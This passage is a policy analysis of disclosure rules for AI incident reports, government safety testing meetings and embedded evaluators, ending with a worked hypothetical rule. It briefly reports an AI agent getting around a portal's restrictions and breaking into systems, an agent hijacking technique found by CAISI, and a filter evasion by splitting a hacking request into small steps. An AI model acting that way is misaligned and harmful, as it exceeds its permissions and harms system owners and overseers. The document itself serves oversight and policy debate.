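SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because the agent caused no known death or injury. The FRONTIER Act might have required it, if getting around the portal's restrictions counts as a loss of control. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to report after learning enough about the incident. A report on September 10 would have been 7 to 37 days late, depending on when in August OpenAI reached that point, and the maximum penalty would have been $7 million to $37 million.

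But that report would have gone to the US Commerce Department. The bill's reporting section doesn't require a company to tell a system's owner that the company's model broke into it, and foreign governments aren't on California's list of bodies that may receive incident reports, so a developer could have complied fully with both the bill and California's rules without telling Australia.

### Legalistic reports and informal talk

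Some people worry that a duty to report would make developers less candid about everything else. They fear that lawyers would write the required reports and engineers would stop mentioning anything the law didn't cover. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, predicted that publicity would have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could treat proposed standards as "a ceiling rather than a floor", and that pressure to disclose governance practices publicly could discourage companies from examining those practices closely.

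That last effect could be serious under the reporting laws, because their deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident or has enough facts to suspect one. A company that never looks into a strange entry in its records may never have to report it. OpenAI reportedly found the Australian access by reviewing its models' past behavior. A 72-hour deadline might have made OpenAI notify officials sooner, but it would also have given the company a reason to avoid such reviews. Confidentiality reduces this problem, since a company has less to fear from what it finds if the public won't read about it. Regular outside assessments reduce it further, because the company is no longer the only one looking for incidents.

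Supporters of compulsory reports can reply that a legal duty sets only a minimum. SB 53 doesn't stop a company from telling officials more, and it encourages voluntary reports about less powerful models. The best evidence that compulsory and voluntary reporting can coexist comes from the nuclear industry, where INPO collected employees' accounts of events that plant operators also had to report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

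But INPO had no legal power over the plants. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, would receive the compulsory reports and could penalize a developer by suspending its model. An engineer discussing an odd result with a CAISI tester might wonder whether the remark would show that the company already knew enough to start the 72-hour clock. California creates less of this problem because its reports go to a state office that plays no part in federal testing.

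So far, compulsory reporting in California hasn't visibly driven developers away from informal contact. CAISI announced its work with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, four months after SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence, because the law covers so few incidents that it gives engineers little reason to change what they say. California's first annual report, due in January 2027, may not provide much better evidence. If it contains no incidents, readers won't know whether none met the law's definition or companies failed to report them.

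## Disclosure rules compared, and a rule for AI meetings worked through

The table compares the disclosure rules from the earlier sections. "General law" means the federal ban on knowingly making a material false statement to an agency, which also applies in private meetings.

| Regime | What becomes public, and when | Must the company take part? | Penalty for falsehood | Evidence on candor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
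| US review of AI models | Some test findings until June 2026, almost nothing since | No | General law | Companies cooperated while reports appeared |
| British AI testing | Some findings, after testing | No | None in the agreements, which have no legal force | Companies kept cooperating |
| European Commission meeting lists | Subject and brief minutes, within two weeks | No | None in the publishing rule | Lobbying continued |
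| Sunshine Act commissions | The debate itself, unless exempt | Applies to officials | Not applicable | Commissioners report less open debate |
| Federal Reserve transcripts | Nearly every word, after five years | Applies to officials | Not applicable | Fewer questions, more data |
| Consumer product meetings | Notice a week ahead, summary within 20 days | Usually not | General law | None measured |
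| Consumer product hazard reports | Usually nothing before a remedy, complaint or safety finding | Yes | General law; civil penalties for late reports | Peloton allegedly reported late despite confidentiality |
| Nuclear regulator | Notice ten days ahead, summary afterward | Operators must answer its questions | Fines and prosecution | One operator lied in formal answers |
| Nuclear industry's own reports | Nothing | No legal duty | Peer pressure | Industry predicted less frankness if published |
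| Drug approval | Reviews after approval; some refusal letters since 2025 | Yes, to sell the drug | General law | A lawyer reports more guarded meetings |
| FCC memos | Summary, usually within two business days | No, but companies that meet officials must file | General law; fines for breaking the filing rules | Meetings continued |
| White House and bank-rule logs | Attendance and subject | No | General law | Meetings continued |
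| Pilots' reports to NASA | Reports without names | No | General law | Heavy use, encouraged by a waiver of penalties |
| Cyber threat sharing | Nothing | No | General law | An official saw no drop when protection lapsed |
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks and model reports; incident reports stay confidential | Yes | Up to $1 million | Too new to judge |

Only the Federal Reserve evidence comes from comparing the same people before and after disclosure changed, and those people were officials. Anyone designing a rule for AI meetings therefore has to rely partly on reasoning about who could be harmed by each kind of information.

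### What officials can see and the public can't

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in 2024, recommends publishing general facts about a model's risks, especially risks that other models have already shown. People who can fix a specific vulnerability should hear about it first. Companies can publish what their competitors already know, and give sensitive commercial information to the government if the government can keep it secure.

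Bommasani and colleagues lean toward publication because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. They also argue that AI companies could disclose much more without sacrificing security or trade secrets. That is plausible for safety policies and testing methods, but disclosing a filter's unfixed failure does conflict with security.

An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), gives the general public no role. Only the government would learn about a model's training data, hardware and planned uses. Test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own. The government would know which company had reported a problem, but the other recipients might get a version without the company's name. Three of the ten authors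 worked at Google DeepMind or wrote the paper while there, so they had reason to take companies' worries seriously.

Both works propose sharing safety warnings more widely than business secrets. A company may want to guard these warnings more closely, because a failed safeguard is embarrassing. But the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a developer that keeps a jailbreak secret may leave its competitors' customers exposed.

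### Publishing the rules and the outcome

Protect Democracy's lawsuit seeks part of this arrangement, the review framework but not the test results. Under a full version, the government would publish which models qualify for review, which officials see them and how each review ended. Anthropic's draft bill would make developers test their most powerful models and be open with the public about the findings, a spokesperson said in AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

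If the government published only rules and outcomes, nothing an engineer said in a meeting would appear, so the effect on candor should be small. Officials could avoid disclosure by never declaring an outcome, as happened with GPT-5.6. To prevent this, a rule would need to require a dated statement at the end of every review, even if officials made no recommendation.

Companies could also move their testing outside government. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reports. FOIA covers federal agencies, so if a developer told only SAFA about a flaw, the government might have nothing to publish.

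Publishing only the outcome may also tell readers too little. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told the California group that rating a model's overall risk "low" or "medium" has limited value, because independent experts can't check how the developer reached the rating. That is a good objection if the aim is to let outsiders judge a model's safety. But readers could still learn from outcomes alone, for example, that officials held one company's model for 30 days and its rival's for three.

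### A prompt log and a delayed summary

The ACUS committee suggested a similar exchange for commissioners in 1995. For AI, officials could log each meeting within days and publish a summary after the developer had repaired any flaws discussed. This would keep unrepaired flaws confidential while letting the public see who had access to officials.

CAISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 is an encouraging precedent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, and published a description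 of the attack that September. But OpenAI chose to publish this account and had a quick fix to report.

A company could evade the log by phoning instead of meeting, unless the log also covered calls. It could also delay the summary indefinitely by never finishing the repair, so the rule would need a deadline.

Delaying disclosure does little to reduce the risk of lawsuits. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. After that, a developer's lawyers may treat every meeting summary as evidence for a plaintiff. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting. A narrower law could keep plaintiffs from using the summary in court while still letting them sue over the harm. A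 law that also blocked those suits would leave injured people uncompensated in order to make companies more candid.

### Full access for an independent reviewer

Congress already has some of this access, because FOIA doesn't authorize agencies to withhold records from it. Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would put independent evaluators under the Commerce Department, although the AI companies might pay them, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

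A reviewer who reads everything and publishes only a conclusion can protect the technical details, and the public doesn't have to rely entirely on the officials who held the meeting. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients of safety information to have secure systems, technical skill, independence, and the resources and authority to act, and the reviewer needs these too. A congressional committee is independent of the agency, but its staff would probably need help to judge a jailbreak test. An inspector general, who audits a department from within, might handle confidential files more securely but would also need to borrow testers.

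Officials could keep a bad result out of the file by discussing it aloud and not writing it down, and a developer could leave it out of the meeting. To catch a developer's omission, the reviewer would have to compare CAISI's notes with the company's test records, which would require the company's consent or a new law.

After the Anthropic episode, a developer may also fear this kind of disclosure more than publication, because each additional official who reads a report might act on it or leak it.

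### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The White House Accord later that month included a broader pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

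The companies have since agreed to quite different terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's arrangement with METR. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. The commentator thezvi quotes many of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

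| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Work laptops, office space and tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Material for checking four agreed claims; no access to internal Slack messages |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | OpenAI approves the employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
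| Publication | Anthropic has waived its right to block reports | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavorable |

Embedded evaluators can find what a company left out of a government meeting by reading the test records and asking a junior engineer what went wrong. METR and Apollo can also tell readers how redactions affected their reports.

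A company can limit what evaluators find by narrowing their assignment. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehavior by OpenAI's models, but the first phase covers only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, another of the four evaluators, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to thezvi, none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

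Evaluators also depend on the companies' consent. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its work. It let companies leave the exercise silently, set a high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases withheld unflattering claims. This suggests that private access can make an evaluator less candid with the public.

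Paying evaluators creates a similar problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

Employees may be afraid to talk as well. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, employees who aren't sure which conversations the company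 allows have a reason to avoid them all.

Embedded evaluators can't replace meetings with CAISI. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The reported terms also don't mention any duty to tell the government about a serious finding.

### Giving the public a say

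Austin argues that AI governance should be representative, transparent and accountable, and objects to executives and officials making the decisions in "backroom meetings". Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Austin also criticizes SAFA, whose founders modeled it on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees that body, but no agency would oversee SAFA.

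The public could help write the rules without attending a meeting about an unrepaired flaw. California's working group released a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and described its changes in the final version that June. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the group to address the First Amendment's limits on compelled disclosure, and the group discussed them in the final version. Officials could likewise publish a draft of the federal review framework for comment. They could also hold open meetings on which tests to require, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission does for product standards. Smaller AI developers, who weren't invited to the August briefing, could then comment.

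### An invented meeting

Suppose a developer meets a CAISI tester on March 1, 2027, about a model it plans to release on March 31. The developer says the model has found serious flaws in a widely used web server program, and the program's makers don't know about them. It also says that a filter meant to refuse hacking requests fails when a user splits an attack into small steps. No law requires the developer to report either problem.

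A reasonable rule could combine a prompt log, a delayed summary and an independent reviewer:

| When | What the public gets | What others get |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day | Nothing | The web server's makers get details of its flaws; other participating developers get a warning about the filter problem without the company's name |
| By March 8 | A log entry naming CAISI, the company and "security testing" | The developer gets CAISI's minutes to check |
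| At release | How long CAISI had the model, how good it is at finding software flaws in general terms, and which safeguards passed CAISI's own tests | The independent reviewer gets the full results |
| 30 days after CAISI confirms a repair, but not before release | What failed, who found it and how long the repair took | The reviewer gets the repair records |
| March 1, 2028 | The minutes, without individuals' names, trade secrets or attack methods that still work | The reviewer gets the reason for every deletion |

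Regular meetings would make it harder for competitors to infer a launch from the log entry, because one more entry in a regular series reveals very little. OpenAI, for example, met Britain's AISI weekly during one testing project.

The two problems need separate deadlines because different people have to fix them. The developer can repair its own filter, perhaps within days, but the web server's makers have to write an update and their customers have to install it. The developer shouldn't be able to keep its filter problem secret just because someone else's software is still vulnerable.

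The rule is difficult to apply when a filter still fails on March 31. CAISI can't stop the release under a voluntary program. Publishing the failure would help attackers, but leaving it out might lead customers to think the filter worked. CAISI could list the filter as "not confirmed", the same label it would give a safeguard it had never tested. A company that hid the failure would get a better label only if CAISI tested the filter and missed the problem. Even a "confirmed" label should refer only to the tests CAISI ran. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about a model outside the settings where researchers tested it.

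CAISI staff working on the model and the Commerce Department's inspector general, acting as the independent reviewer, would see the full record. The congressional committees that oversee the department could ask for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which imposed the controls on Anthropic, would receive it only if CAISI's director found an imminent danger, recorded the reason and told the developer. Congress would have to put this limit into law to make it reliable, because the commerce secretary is in charge of both CAISI and the bureau.

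A developer could ask for more secrecy, but only the government could grant it. CAISI's director could delay a summary once, for 30 days. A Commerce official outside CAISI would have to approve any further delay, for up to 60 days at a time. The only acceptable reasons would be that the flaw can still be exploited or that publication would help someone attack another system. Embarrassment, a lawsuit or the developer's share price wouldn't justify a delay. The inspector general shouldn't approve extensions, since that office would later have to audit them.

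If the filter were still broken 90 days after the meeting, CAISI would publish a notice that it was withholding a summary, without naming the company. After a year, only the commerce secretary could keep the flaw secret, and would have to give the committees written reasons and renew the decision every year. An outside evaluator could check the deletions from the published minutes. Anthropic has already allowed a similar check. It gave METR an unredacted risk report, and METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

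CAISI should explain these terms before the meeting and promise to keep the rest confidential. Otherwise, the developer may assume that everything it says will be made public, and so say nothing.

Under delayed publication, there may be little room to add readers. The hypothetical company described earlier kept quiet once the risk of an early leak passed about 5%. If the government's technical help were worth $10 million to the company instead of $5 million, it would accept a risk of up to about 19%. Better technical help might therefore increase candor more than removing one reader from the list would, but CAISI has little money to provide it.
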